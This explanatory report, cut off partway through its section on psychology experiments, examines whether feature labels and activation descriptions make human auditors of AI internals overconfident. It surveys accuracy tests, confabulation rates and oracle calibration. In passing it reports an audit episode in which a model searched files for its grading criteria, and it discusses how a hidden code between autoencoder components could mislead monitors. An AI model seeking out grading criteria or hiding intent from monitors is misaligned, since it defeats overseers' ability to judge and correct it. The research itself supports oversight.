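# Do natural-language feature labels make human auditors of AI internals overconfident?

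## What feature labels are and what overconfidence means here

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as Claude and Gemini, computes its answers using long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a human reader. Interpretability research tries to turn those numbers into something people can understand. One of its main tools splits a model's internal activity into thousands or millions of parts, called features, and gives each a label, which is a short phrase such as "requests for secrecy". Another language model usually writes the label. Auditors, people who examine a model for hidden or unintended behaviour, rely on these labels because little else in the tools is in English.

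Researchers don't yet know whether feature labels help auditors find real flaws or mainly make them more confident in their conclusions. No published experiment appears to have tested this directly by randomly giving labels to some human auditors and not others, then comparing the two groups on models whose flaws the experimenters knew. The evidence is therefore indirect, and comes from tests of the labels themselves, psychology experiments, studies of programmers and of people using AI explanations, and audits done by software. Interpreting it requires knowing where labels come from and what it would mean for them to make someone overconfident.

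### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, every layer outputs a list of numbers. Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*, call this output an activation. In practice, a single number in the list rises for many unrelated things. The usual explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a model represents more concepts than it has numbers to hold them, so it spreads each concept over many numbers.

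On that view a concept corresponds to a direction, a particular pattern across the whole list that can be present strongly, weakly or not at all. A feature is one such direction. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that searches for them. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from the company Anthropic. The first half of an SAE turns an activation *x* into a much longer list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. The second half tries to rebuild the activation from the few that remain:

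*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁(*x*)·*d*₁ + *f*₂(*x*)·*d*₂ + …

Here *d*₁ is the direction of the first feature, *f*₁(*x*) is how strongly that feature is active, and *b* is a fixed offset. Training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt activation plus a penalty that grows with the total strength of the active features, which pushes the network to use few features at a time. The largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 on average were active on any one token. Their SAEs rebuilt the activations imperfectly, accounting for at least 65% of the variation.

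This training uses no words. It produces features as numbered directions, which need not match concepts that people have names for. Someone has to name them afterwards.

### How a feature gets its label

The obvious way to learn what a feature responds to is to run a lot of text through the model and read the passages on which the feature is active. These passages, called activating examples, are the raw evidence behind any label. About 12 million features in Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE were active at least once in a sample of ten million tokens. At a minute per feature, one person would need 200,000 hours to read their examples, or roughly a century of full-time work. Language models can write the labels instead. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, put the cost of their labelling method at $200 per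 million features.

Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, has a page for a feature in a small, older model. The feature's strongest activating example, with an activation of 33.24, is the word "secrecy" in a sentence about lifting a "veil of secrecy" to benefit developing countries. The sixteen strongest examples are all of that word, in text about offshore banking, the secret ballot, the US National Security Agency and the artist Banksy. The word "secretive" comes next, at little more than half the strength, followed by "confidentiality", "guarded" and "opaque". Examples with activations below 5 are more loosely related to secrecy, such as tax havens, an effort to obfuscate computer code and a man sealing a deal. The feature is active on 0.026% of tokens, about one in 4,000.

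A labelling model then describes the feature. According to Neuronpedia's guide, *SAE Features*, the site showed the strongest examples for many of its features to GPT-3.5-Turbo or GPT-4, two OpenAI models, and asked what the feature was about. For each feature, Paulo and colleagues give Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, 40 passages of 32 tokens. They mark the active words in each passage with double angle brackets and list the activation strengths after it. They tell the model to describe concisely what the examples have in common, and they let it leave out uninformative examples. They also tell it, "Do not make lists of possible interpretations." One of Neuronpedia's labelling methods also requires concise answers, and it shows the model only the most active tokens with a little text around them.

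Short labels make sense when there are millions of features. But a short label doesn't show the auditor the second-best interpretation or how consistent the examples were.

The secrecy feature received two labels, "phrases related to secrecy or hidden information" and "concepts related to secrecy and confidentiality". Both are fair summaries, but the examples are mostly journalism that *mentions* secrecy, and none shows a speaker concealing something. An auditor who asks a model about its aims and finds "hidden information" among the active features could easily take the phrase as a sign that the model is hiding information, which the examples don't support.

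A label also depends on choices that the auditor never sees. Paulo and colleagues labelled one feature twice. Using only the examples that activated it most strongly produced a label about "the concept of a buffer", something that separates or shields. A sample from its whole activation range led to a broader label that included the slang word "buff" and the television character Buffy, and this label predicted the feature's activity better. For another feature, the strongest examples pointed plainly to food, but the wider sample produced a vague label about prepositions and possession. The label also depends on which model writes it. Neuronpedia shows one feature with labels from three models. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote only "explain" or "explanation", whereas GPT-4o-mini described instances of the word "explain" and added a claim about their purpose, that they indicated "a focus on clarifying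 information".

*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) notes that most labelling still works from examples in this way. The paper's method instead trains a language model to write the label from the feature's direction. A related tool produces an activation description, which is a free-form account of a single internal state rather than a fixed phrase for one feature. Anthropic used such descriptions in the April 2026 system card (the safety report published with a model) for Claude Mythos Preview, and warns there that they may contain specific false claims (confabulations).

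A typical Neuronpedia page shows the feature's label at the top left. It also shows the activating examples, some statistics, the output words that the feature makes more likely, and a box where visitors can try the feature on their own text. Some labels have an accuracy score, and users can vote on them. An auditor can therefore check one label in a few minutes, but checking the label of every feature in a search result would take much longer.

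### What auditors do with labels

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment auditing as "investigating AI systems for hidden or unintended behaviors". Researchers outside the companies that build the models now also have tools for doing this with features. In *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), Google DeepMind publicly released SAEs for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. The company hopes researchers will use the SAEs to audit AI agents.

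Auditors usually start by searching for relevant features. Neuronpedia lets users search more than 50 million features and similar directions, either by comparing a query with the text of the labels or by running a passage through a model to see which features become active. A label search can miss a feature that tracks exactly the flaw an auditor is looking for if its label is bland or mistaken, and the auditor has no way of noticing. Templeton and colleagues mostly searched by running passages. They gave the model a prompt on the topic of interest, looked at the most active features, and used contrasting prompts to discard those that were responding to grammar or punctuation. They report that labels made all their search methods "much more effective", because a label is a kind of "variable name" that can be read at a glance. This is testimony from experienced users about speed and convenience.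 They did not measure whether labels led them to more correct conclusions.

A suspicious label then suggests a hypothesis about the model, but some labels are better supported than others. One feature of Google's Gemma 2 model is labelled "contexts involving secrecy and deception, particularly regarding interactions and relationships", but the output words it promotes most, according to its Neuronpedia page, are "sees", "see" and "notice". Those words fit a feature for perceiving or finding out at least as well as one for deceiving. A label of this kind describes the text that activates a feature, while the promoted words show the feature's effect on what comes next, so the mismatch doesn't refute the label, but it is a reason to read some examples. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, treats every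 feature description as a hypothesis and classes a label based only on selected activating examples as weak evidence. A label deserves more trust if it predicts the feature's activity on new passages, and more still if it also does so on passages chosen to make it fail and distinguishes the feature from similar ones.

A correct feature label does not show that the model behaves as the label suggests. Templeton and colleagues, who found features for deception, power-seeking and secrecy, caution that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different. Even an honest model needs some representation of deceit to summarise a spy novel.

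Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos Preview shows one way to get from features to a verdict. The team chose features that matched a list of worrying concepts, such as deception and unsafe behaviour, and measured how active each became in transcripts sampled from the model's training. They flagged a transcript when a feature's peak activity reached the 99th percentile of a reference set. Software based on Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and discarded those where the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction. Staff then reviewed the most concerning groups by hand. In one episode, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for files about how its task would be scored, and the model eventually found the grading criteria. The reviewers could see the model's actions as well as the label, so their verdict did not depend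 on the label alone. For the same reason, nobody can tell from such a case how much the words "strategic manipulation" added to what the reviewers would have concluded from the transcript.

### Accuracy, confidence and overconfidence

To score auditors against known answers, researchers use planted flaws, which are behaviours they deliberately train into a model. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 such models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. When an auditor judges a mix of flawed and clean models, a hit is a flawed model that the auditor calls flawed, and a false alarm is a clean model that the auditor calls flawed. An auditor who calls every model flawed gets every hit, so measuring discrimination, the ability to tell flawed models from clean ones, requires counting false alarms too. This matters for labels because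 a page full of phrases about deception might make an auditor readier to call *any* model flawed, which would raise both hits and false alarms.

Confidence is the probability an auditor gives that their own verdict is right. Psychologists commonly ask for it straight after each decision. In *Authority cues and metacognitive miscalibration in linguistic judgment* (2026), an experiment on revising English–Chinese translations, participants rated from 0 to 100 how sure they were of each choice, and the researchers subtracted accuracy from confidence. Calibration is the match between the two. *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging* gives the example of a person who believes they got 75% of a set of face–name pairs right and did get 75% right. That person is calibrated. Overconfidence is the excess:

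overconfidence = average confidence − share of verdicts that are right

Suppose an auditor examines ten models, gives each verdict with 90% confidence, and gets seven right. Average confidence is 90% and accuracy is 70%, so the auditor is overconfident by 20 percentage points. At 90% confidence, the auditor should have expected about one wrong verdict. Ten verdicts are weak evidence, though, because an auditor whose true accuracy was 90% would still get three or more wrong about 7% of the time. The 20-point gap would also be the same whether the three errors were false alarms or missed flaws, although a missed flaw may let a dangerous model through.

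The same auditor also assigns 90% confidence to every verdict, so the ratings don't show which three to distrust. The subtraction does not capture this shortcoming. In *How to measure metacognition*, Fleming and Lau (2014) review ways to measure whether people are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. They warn that ordinary correlations between confidence and accuracy can mislead because response habits distort them.

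Measuring the effect of labels requires comparing auditors who have them with auditors who don't, on accuracy as well as confidence. *Abnormalities of confidence in psychiatry*, a review of 83 studies, notes that changes in performance can confound measures of confidence. *Reverse engineering of metacognition* defines a confidence bias as a tendency to give higher or lower confidence ratings when accuracy is held constant. Suppose, for illustration, that auditors without labels are right 60% of the time and 70% confident on average.

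| Effect of adding labels | Share right | Average confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and confidence both rise | 80% | 90% | 10 points |
| Only confidence rises | 60% | 90% | 30 points |
| Only accuracy rises | 80% | 70% | −10 points |
| Neither changes | 60% | 70% | 10 points |

In the top row, the auditors become much more confident, which is justified because their verdicts improve by just as much. Critics of labels fear the result in the next row, where confidence rises by the same amount but accuracy doesn't improve. Where only accuracy rises, the auditors end up underconfident and might waste time rechecking sound verdicts, but the labels are still useful. In the last row, the labels do little harm but don't help.

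Real results could easily fall between these rows. Labels might lower accuracy, for instance by leading auditors to investigate features with misleading names. Or accuracy might rise from 60% to 70% while confidence rises from 70% to 95%. The auditors' verdicts would then be more accurate, but their overconfidence would grow from 10 points to 25, and anyone relying on them to decide whether to release a model would have to discount their stated confidence more heavily.

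## Tests of whether labels and descriptions are accurate

An auditor's confidence in a label is justified only if labels of that kind are usually right. Tests so far suggest that feature labels describe the examples that activate a feature most strongly fairly well, and the rest of the feature's behaviour less well. Activation descriptions usually get the topic right, but most of their claims are not supported by the text the model was processing.

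### How researchers score a label

There is no established correct answer for what a feature means, so researchers test whether a label predicts the feature's activity on new passages, with another language model as the judge. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) describes the usual procedures. In detection, the judge reads the label and a passage, then decides whether the feature is active anywhere in it. In fuzzing, the passage has a highlighted word, and the judge decides whether the feature is active on that word. In simulation, the judge predicts how strongly the feature responds to each word. Simulation needs a large model and a lot of computing, so newer work tends to use the simpler yes-or-no tasks.

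The judge's answers are used to calculate precision and recall. Precision is the share of passages judged to fit the label that activate the feature. Recall is the share of passages activating the feature that are judged to fit the label. Take the "buffer" feature that Paulo and colleagues labelled twice, which also responds to "buff" and "Buffy". Suppose, using invented counts, that the feature is active in 100 of 1,000 passages. The 20 strongest are about buffers, and the other 80 contain "buff" or "Buffy". A judge given the label "the concept of a buffer" picks those 20 passages, plus five about protective barriers on which the feature is inactive.

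| | Feature active | Feature inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Passage fits the label | 20 | 5 |
| Passage does not fit the label | 80 | 895 |

Precision is 20 out of 25, or 80%. Recall is 20 out of 100, or 20%. The judge is still right about 915 of the 1,000 passages, so plain accuracy would be 91.5%. If the test took all its active passages from the 20 strongest, recall would be 100%.

Auditors need both measures to be high. An auditor who sees this feature active will infer that the model is processing something about buffers, and will be right one time in five. If precision is low, an auditor who sees that a feature is inactive cannot reliably conclude that the concept is absent.

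### Strong and weak activations

Features seem to respond to different things at different activation strengths. Paulo and Belrose tested this without using labels. They showed a judge five short passages, four of which activated the same feature, and asked for the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The researchers did the task themselves for 105 features of a small model and averaged 64% accuracy, rising to 78% when the active passages came from the top of the feature's range. In a variant, all five passages activated the feature, but four came from the strongest tenth of its activations and one from the weakest. Llama 3.1 70B picked out the weak passage 51% of the time. It should have managed only about 20% if the feature had meant the same thing at every strength.

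In the same experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet also did the odd-one-out task. Its score for each feature correlated with the human score at 0.83, where 1 would mean that both ranked the features identically. The humans mostly did a little better than the model. This is decent evidence that a language model can stand in for a person in sorting passages, but weaker evidence about labels, because neither the humans nor the model saw any. A person and a model might sort passages alike but interpret a label such as "strategic manipulation" differently.

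Automatic judges also have trouble with partial fits. In *FADE* (2025), a method for scoring labels, Puri, Jain and colleagues compared ratings from GPT-4o mini with those from the larger GPT-4o. The smaller model agreed 93% of the time when GPT-4o rated a concept as absent from a passage, but 45% of the time when GPT-4o rated it as partly present.

A label's score depends heavily on which passages the testers choose. One researcher had a model label 40 features of Gemma 3 27B from only the five strongest examples of each, then tested the labels on the next ten. Detection and fuzzing scores were close to chance. One label referred to the online marketplace Redbubble, which the three strongest examples mentioned, but the fourth looked like a honey shop's FAQ and the eighth was about an Indian bandit. The test was small, and five examples are few to write a label from, so the result is weak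 evidence about labels in general. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) drew a larger sample of features from Gemma 2 2B, and about two-thirds scored at least 0.9 on a standard automatic test. Their sample excluded rare features and those that needed a long stretch of text to become active. To interpret a score of 0.9, an auditor would need to know how the testers chose the passages.

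### When the label fits but the feature is inactive

Some labels are too broad. Puri and colleagues describe a feature labeled "belt" that responds to the idiom "under someone's belt". The examples that activate it most strongly all contain the word "belt", so the label looks right beside them, but sentences about belts in general do not activate the feature.

FADE measures this problem with a score called clarity. A language model writes new sentences from the label alone, and the researchers check whether the feature responds to them more strongly than to random text. A clarity of 0 means no difference and 1 means perfect separation. For 1,000 features from an SAE with about 16,000 features, Neuronpedia's labels had an average clarity of 0.43. Their average purity, which measures whether the strong activations belong only to the labelled concept, was higher, at 0.60. For an SAE four times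 as large, clarity averaged 0.29 and purity 0.56. Puri and colleagues suggest that larger SAEs split concepts more finely, which makes the exact concept harder to put into words.

Puri and colleagues raised clarity to 0.57 for the smaller SAE and 0.46 for the larger by writing labels with their own prompts. They had used FADE to improve those prompts, so some of the gain may come from fitting the labels to the test.

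Ordinary tests can miss over-broad labels for rare features. Suppose a feature is active in one passage in 1,000, and its label also fits 1% of the passages where the feature is inactive. In a test with equal numbers of active and inactive passages, that 1% error rate looks excellent. But in 100,000 typical passages, the label would fit about 1,000 where the feature is inactive and at most 100 where it is active. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) made the test harder by choosing inactive sentences that closely resemble the activating ones. They found that existing labels tend to be too broad and that close comparisons are better at revealing this.

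A feature can also fail to activate on text that matches its activating examples in every way a person would notice. Tian and colleagues measured this without labels, to rule out bad wording as the cause. They gave a language model 15 activating examples for each feature, asked it to write ten similar passages, and counted how many of them activated the feature. Of 1,347 features with automatic scores of at least 0.9, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 that activated on a fifth or fewer.

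To check whether the generated passages were poor imitations, human raters compared passages with a feature's real examples without knowing where each passage came from. They called 79% of the generated passages that had failed to activate the feature "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of genuine activating passages. They rated only one of the 62 failures as unrelated. When Tian and colleagues added automatic labels to the instructions in early trials, the generated passages became less likely to activate the feature. They attributed this to labels that were too general or imprecise.

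On these figures, only about 6% of well-scored features have the problem. But the researchers excluded features that appeared fewer than 15 times in two million tokens, and these rare features may matter most to someone looking for unusual behaviour. For the largest SAEs, with about a million features, they had to exclude 79% of the features. The remaining features had an average response rate of 85–87%, compared with 92–94% for SAEs with 65,000 features.

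#### The same meaning in another script

Serbian readers use both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and software can convert text from one to the other without loss. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, used this to change how a sentence looks while keeping its words and meaning. The 300 sentences came from news, children's reference and travel texts, and had professional translations into Russian and Serbian. Claude wrote reworded versions, which native speakers checked and corrected.

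The features came from Gemma 3 27B. To qualify, a feature had to be active both on an English sentence and on a reworded Russian version of it, which is good evidence that it tracked the meaning. Its Neuronpedia label also had to describe content, such as "Olympic athletes" or "diseases and conditions", as opposed to grammar or spelling. If the label is right, the feature should be active on every version of the sentence. Karne counted how often it was not:

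| Version of the sentence | Missed at layer 16 | Missed at layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| English, reworded | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Russian, original translation | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin script | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic script | 21.3% | 34.6% |

Features late in the model missed Serbian about four times as often as reworded English. For example, the "Olympic athletes" feature was inactive on the Cyrillic version of a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier, although it responded to the other three versions. Labels from two different models gave nearly the same results, which suggests that the misses were due to the features rather than the wording of the labels. A manual check of some of the features with misses found that their labels mostly described their strongest examples correctly, so a reader would have had no warning of the misses.

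The fourfold gap probably overstates the problem. Karne chose features because they responded to the English and Russian sentences, which favoured those two languages. The study also looked only at the last token of each sentence, and a more general feature may have become active in place of the one that failed. The difference between the two Serbian scripts is more reliable, because the selection favoured neither of them. At layer 53 the features missed Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as Latin, with a 95% interval from 1.23 to 1.48. Karne attributes this to models seeing much less Serbian Cyrillic in training, and the order of the miss rates is consistent with that. An auditor searching for a "deception" feature might therefore find deception in English transcripts but miss the same content in other languages or scripts.

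### One label on many features

Even when a label is accurate, an auditor may not be able to tell which feature it belongs to. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) examined 722 features that human experts had labelled in two small models. The experts had used only 235 different labels. Among the features, 82.1% shared a label with at least one other, and 101 were labelled "plural nouns".

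McCann also calculated how much a label narrows down the possible features. Identifying one feature among 722 takes log₂ 722, or about 9.5 bits of information, where each bit halves the number of candidates. The label supplies 6.65 bits on average and leaves 2.85, equivalent to choosing among about seven features (2^2.85 ≈ 7.2).

Detection scoring can't reveal this, because it tests one feature at a time. If two features have the same label and are active on the same test passages, they get the same score, which can be high. McCann proposes a test that uses pairs of similar features. The judge sees one passage that activates only the first feature and another that activates only the second, and has to tell from the label which passage activates the first feature. A label that fits both features equally well would score around 50%.

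Short labels leave out qualifications that the experts recorded in their notes. Of the 70 features with notes, 39 had at least one note with hedging words such as "mostly" or "sometimes". A note on one "plural nouns" feature read "not sure if spurious".

These figures come from labels that people wrote. McCann expects machine-written labels to overlap more, since labelling models see fewer examples and write in a narrower style. That is plausible but untested. The most common labels in the collection are nearly all about singulars and plurals, so labels for a more varied set of features might overlap less. Some of the overlap may be harmless, since a model can represent the same concept in several layers. The overlap matters if an auditor finds two features labelled "deception" in two transcripts and concludes that the model did the same thing both times.

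Liu and Deng (2026) argue in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* that even a unique and accurate label drawn from activating text cannot specify what would change in the model if someone switched the feature off. FADE's results suggest the same. When Puri and colleagues turned features up or down while the model was writing, the labelled concept seldom became much more common. On a scale where 1 means every continuation contained the concept, Neuronpedia's labels averaged 0.17 for the smaller SAE, and the improved labels did no better.

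### How a natural language autoencoder writes a description

Activation descriptions avoid some of these problems, because a model writes a new description for each activation and can make it as long as necessary. The best-known tool for writing them is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Like an SAE, an NLA compresses an activation and then tries to rebuild it, but the compressed version is English text.

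The process starts with an activation *h*, which the researchers copy from one token in a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model under study. A second model, the verbalizer, is a modified copy of the first. It receives a fixed prompt with one special position, and the researchers insert *h* there in place of the numbers that would normally represent a word. The verbalizer then writes a description *z*, typically a few short paragraphs. A third model, the reconstructor, reads only *z* and outputs its best guess at the original activation. Training tries to make this error small:

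error = ‖*h* − reconstruction from *z*‖²

The reconstructor learns directly from the difference between its guess and *h*. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, which makes it more likely to write the kinds of descriptions that led to good reconstructions. Untrained verbalizers produce nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. A penalty for drifting too far from that starting point helps keep the descriptions readable. The finished NLAs accounted for 60–80% of the variation in the activations, up from 30–40% after training on the summaries alone.

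Training does not test whether a description is true. It relies on the idea that a description good enough to rebuild the activation must contain much of the information in it. Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that a good reconstruction can't guarantee a true description. Suppose the verbalizer always swapped the words "honest" and "deceptive", and the reconstructor had learned to swap them back. The reconstructions would be as good as before, but the descriptions would mislead human readers.

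There is some evidence against that extreme case. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, translated them into French and shuffled their points, and the reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the reconstructor was relying mostly on the text's ordinary meaning. Denamganaï found signs of a private code between verbalizer and reconstructor in one of two NLAs tested, but the code did not explain why descriptions from both were hard to rely on.

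### How much of a description is false

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured confabulation in four NLAs Anthropic had released for open models. A language model split each description into separate claims and compared them with the text the model under study had been reading. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were contradicted by that text or missing from it, and these claims took up more than half of the descriptions' words.

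In one of their examples, the source text explained that Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description was right that the text was giving someone's real name, but the names it contained were "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw the same pattern in Claude Opus 4.6, where the NLA's description of a passage about Korean historical records included a specific chronicle that the passage never mentioned.

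The 76–93% range may include some true claims, because the judge compared the claims with the text so far. It would count a correct statement about what the model was planning to write next as unsupported. The descriptions are still a good guide to what a passage is about, though they are unreliable on details. A second judge, which saw only the description, correctly answered 79–86% of questions about the source text's topic, tone and grammar. It also picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 97% of the time.

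Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest two rules of thumb for readers. Claims about themes are right more often than claims about names or quotations, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. Both rules are based on claims about the text, which researchers can check. Auditors are mostly interested in claims about the model, such as that it suspects a test or plans to mislead someone. Nobody can check these directly, so it is unknown whether the rules apply to them.

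Denamganaï ran a more practical test of whether someone reading the description can tell a true account of a conversation from a false one. For each of about 95 real conversations per model, a language model wrote one true account and several fluent false ones with one or two altered details. Another language model then ranked the accounts using either the NLA's description or the conversation itself. A score of 0% means the ranking was no better than one made with evidence from the wrong conversation, and 100% means it was perfect. The judge scored 12% for one model and about 25% for the other when it used the description, compared with 92–100% when it used the conversation.

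Denamganaï argues that the test matters even though auditors usually have the conversation, because these were the easy cases. If a description can't settle facts stated in the conversation, an auditor has little reason to trust it on matters that only the model's internals could settle. In a further experiment that supports this, Denamganaï put a hint into multiple-choice questions and reran them without it to learn whether the hint had caused the model's answer. A simple statistical classifier could tell from the activations whether it had, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint.

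#### Whether training reduces false claims

More training of the usual kind did not reduce false or unsupported claims in either of two studies. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training in their Claude models. They had reason to expect a fall, because deleting true claims from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. Lek and colleagues repeated the method on three open models and found that unsupported claims became more common as the reconstructions improved. The studies used different models and judges, which may explain why their results differed.

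This is probably because a wrong detail can still be a useful clue. "Scott Gellell" is the wrong name, but the reconstructor can infer from it that the text contains an unusual surname in a certain position, and perhaps roughly how that surname sounds.

Changing the reward helps somewhat. Lek and colleagues built Flow-NLA, in which the reconstructor receives a blurred copy of the activation and uses the description to sharpen it. This rewards a description for ruling out possibilities, even when it doesn't improve a single best guess. Compared with NLAs they trained in the standard way, Flow-NLA reduced the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 84% to 72% for one model, from 78% to 61% for another and from 81% to 73% for the third. The descriptions remained about as informative, but most of their claims were still unsupported or contradicted.

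A more direct remedy is to reward true claims. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Bazzani and Mossing had a language model check the claims during training, and they raised the reward for true claims and lowered it for false ones. The checkable claims became substantially more accurate when this was done only for a final 50 rounds, after 500 rounds of ordinary training. When it was done throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges, because vague descriptions contain few errors. They also found that long training can make descriptions worse for some purposes. Scores on two of their tests, one about the steps behind a mathematical answer and one about the period in which a book was written, rose early in training and then declined while the reconstructions kept improving.

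### Activation oracles and their confidence

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. An auditor can ask it, for example, whether the model is hiding something. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, explain how it works. The model under study reads a prompt, and the researchers record its activations at the last ten tokens, *h*₁ to *h*₁₀. The oracle is the same underlying chat model with a different set of small adjustments. Its own prompt contains ten placeholder tokens followed by the auditor's question. At an early layer, the researchers add each recorded activation to the oracle's own activation *r* at the matching placeholder:

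new *r* = *r* + ‖*r*‖ · *h* / ‖*h*‖

The last term keeps the direction of *h* but rescales it to the length of *r*, so that the added vector is neither too weak nor too strong. The oracle then writes its answer in the normal way. It learned to do this from about a million examples with known answers, such as questions about a hidden instruction or the words near the recorded activations. An NLA differs mainly in that it learns without known answers and describes whatever helps to rebuild the activation.

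An oracle's answers come with no sign of how reliable they are. Torrielli and colleagues tested ways to add one, using models that other researchers or they themselves had trained to keep a word secret. Such a model gives hints about its word but never writes it, so the oracle can find the word only in the activations. The team tested four oracles with 20 secret words and 6,000 questions for each method. They compared five sources of confidence:

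- the number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes when asked how confident it is;
- the probability the oracle gives to the phrase "very high" when it must choose among five levels of confidence;
- the probability the oracle assigned to its answer as it wrote it;
- the share of 20 repeated attempts that gave the same answer;
- the oracle's probability for its preferred word when it has to choose from a list of the 20 candidates.

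The table gives the lowest and highest results among the four oracles. The third column is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is no better than guessing. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Source of confidence | Answers right | Right answer ranked above wrong | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
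| Number the oracle writes | 22–43% | 40–53% | 56–78 points |
| Probability of "very high" | 22–43% | 64–81% | 7–43 points |
| Probability of the answer | 22–43% | 67–91% | 4–26 points |
| Agreement over 20 attempts | 22–43% | 72–89% | 6–18 points |
| Choice from 20 candidates | 53–65% | 92–96% | 8–13 points |

The oracles' written confidence scores were no guide to accuracy, so an auditor would do better to ignore them. One oracle gave a score of 100 on nearly every question but was right about 22% of the time. Another gave higher scores, on average, when it was wrong.

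How often an oracle gave the same answer over repeated attempts was a much better guide to accuracy than its stated confidence. In one pair of examples where the hidden word was "blue", the stated confidence was 100% for both a right and a wrong answer, but over 20 attempts the right answer came up 75% of the time and the wrong one 10%. Having oracles choose from a list worked best. For every oracle, the more confident half of those answers was right at least 90% of the time. Lists work better partly because oracles writing freely often answer with a generic word such as "secret" or "password", even when the activations point to the right word.

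Torrielli and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor looking for an unknown flaw has no list of candidates. The auditor would have to rely instead on repeated attempts or the probability of the answer, either of which is good enough for deciding which answers to check first. The test also covered only single words with exact answers. Nobody has shown that the same methods would give a reliable confidence estimate for a sentence like "the model is trying to avoid detection", which 20 attempts might word in 20 different ways.

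### How readers respond to errors

These error rates alone don't show whether auditors are overconfident, because that also depends on how accurate auditors expect the labels and descriptions to be. An auditor who knows that most specific claims in an NLA description lack support, and treats them as guesses to check, could be well calibrated. An auditor who assumes every label is right would be overconfident even if 95% of them were.

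The studies hardly address whether labels make human auditors overconfident, because language models did most of the reading. When people took part, they picked out odd passages, compared generated text with real examples or corrected translations. None of the studies gave people a wrong label and recorded whether they noticed, how it changed their conclusion or how sure they were afterwards.

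## Psychology experiments on how words change perception and categorization

For nearly two decades, psychologists have compared how people respond to pictures with and without words. The pictures are simple (letters, cartoon aliens, moving dots) and the words are usually right. But these experiments measure how a label affects the person who reads or hears it, which the tests of feature labels did not. Words often help people find the thing named, but they can also make people report things that aren't there. Some of the best-known benefits have proved hard to replicate.

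### The label-feedback hypothesis

Much of this work tests the psychologist Gary Lupyan's label-feedback hypothesis. In the account given by Suffill, van Paridon and Lupyan (2024) in *Mind Melds*, people learn the word "chair" by encountering it alongside many different chairs. Each encounter strengthens the link between the word and the traits that most chairs share, such as a seat and a back. The links to one chair's colour or scratches stay weak because those details vary. Later, seeing a chair activates the word, which feeds activity back to the shared traits and moves the person's impression closer to a typical chair. If the word comes first, the typical traits are already active when the object appears.

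A label should therefore emphasize the traits that make something a good example of its category and de-emphasize the traits peculiar to it. *Categorization in infancy* similarly reports that labels drew babies' attention to what a set of objects had in common, while babies who heard no labels attended more to how the objects varied. An auditor checking a feature label needs to attend to both, because common traits show what the feature is about and variation shows which activating examples the label doesn't fit.

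*Neurolinguistic Relativity* points out that the hypothesis makes the strong assumption that words alter low-level perception in the moment. Years of using a language might instead change the brain in lasting ways. Most of the later dispute is about this assumption.

### Learning new categories

Lupyan, Rakison and McClelland published the classic experiment on labels and learning in 2007. *Replication of 'Language is not Just for Talking'* (Kaicher, 2025) describes the procedure. Participants imagined exploring a planet and had to learn which aliens to approach and which to avoid. The 16 aliens were of two kinds, which differed slightly in the shape of the base and head. On each of 144 trials, a participant chose to approach or escape an alien and heard a bell if the choice was right or a buzz if it was wrong. Some participants then saw or heard a nonsense name for that kind of alien, "leebish"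 or "grecious".

The name came after the answer and the feedback, so it gave no extra information about which aliens were safe, but the people who got names still learned faster. A second cue, in which the alien moved up or down to show where it lived, did not help in the same way, which suggested there was something special about words.

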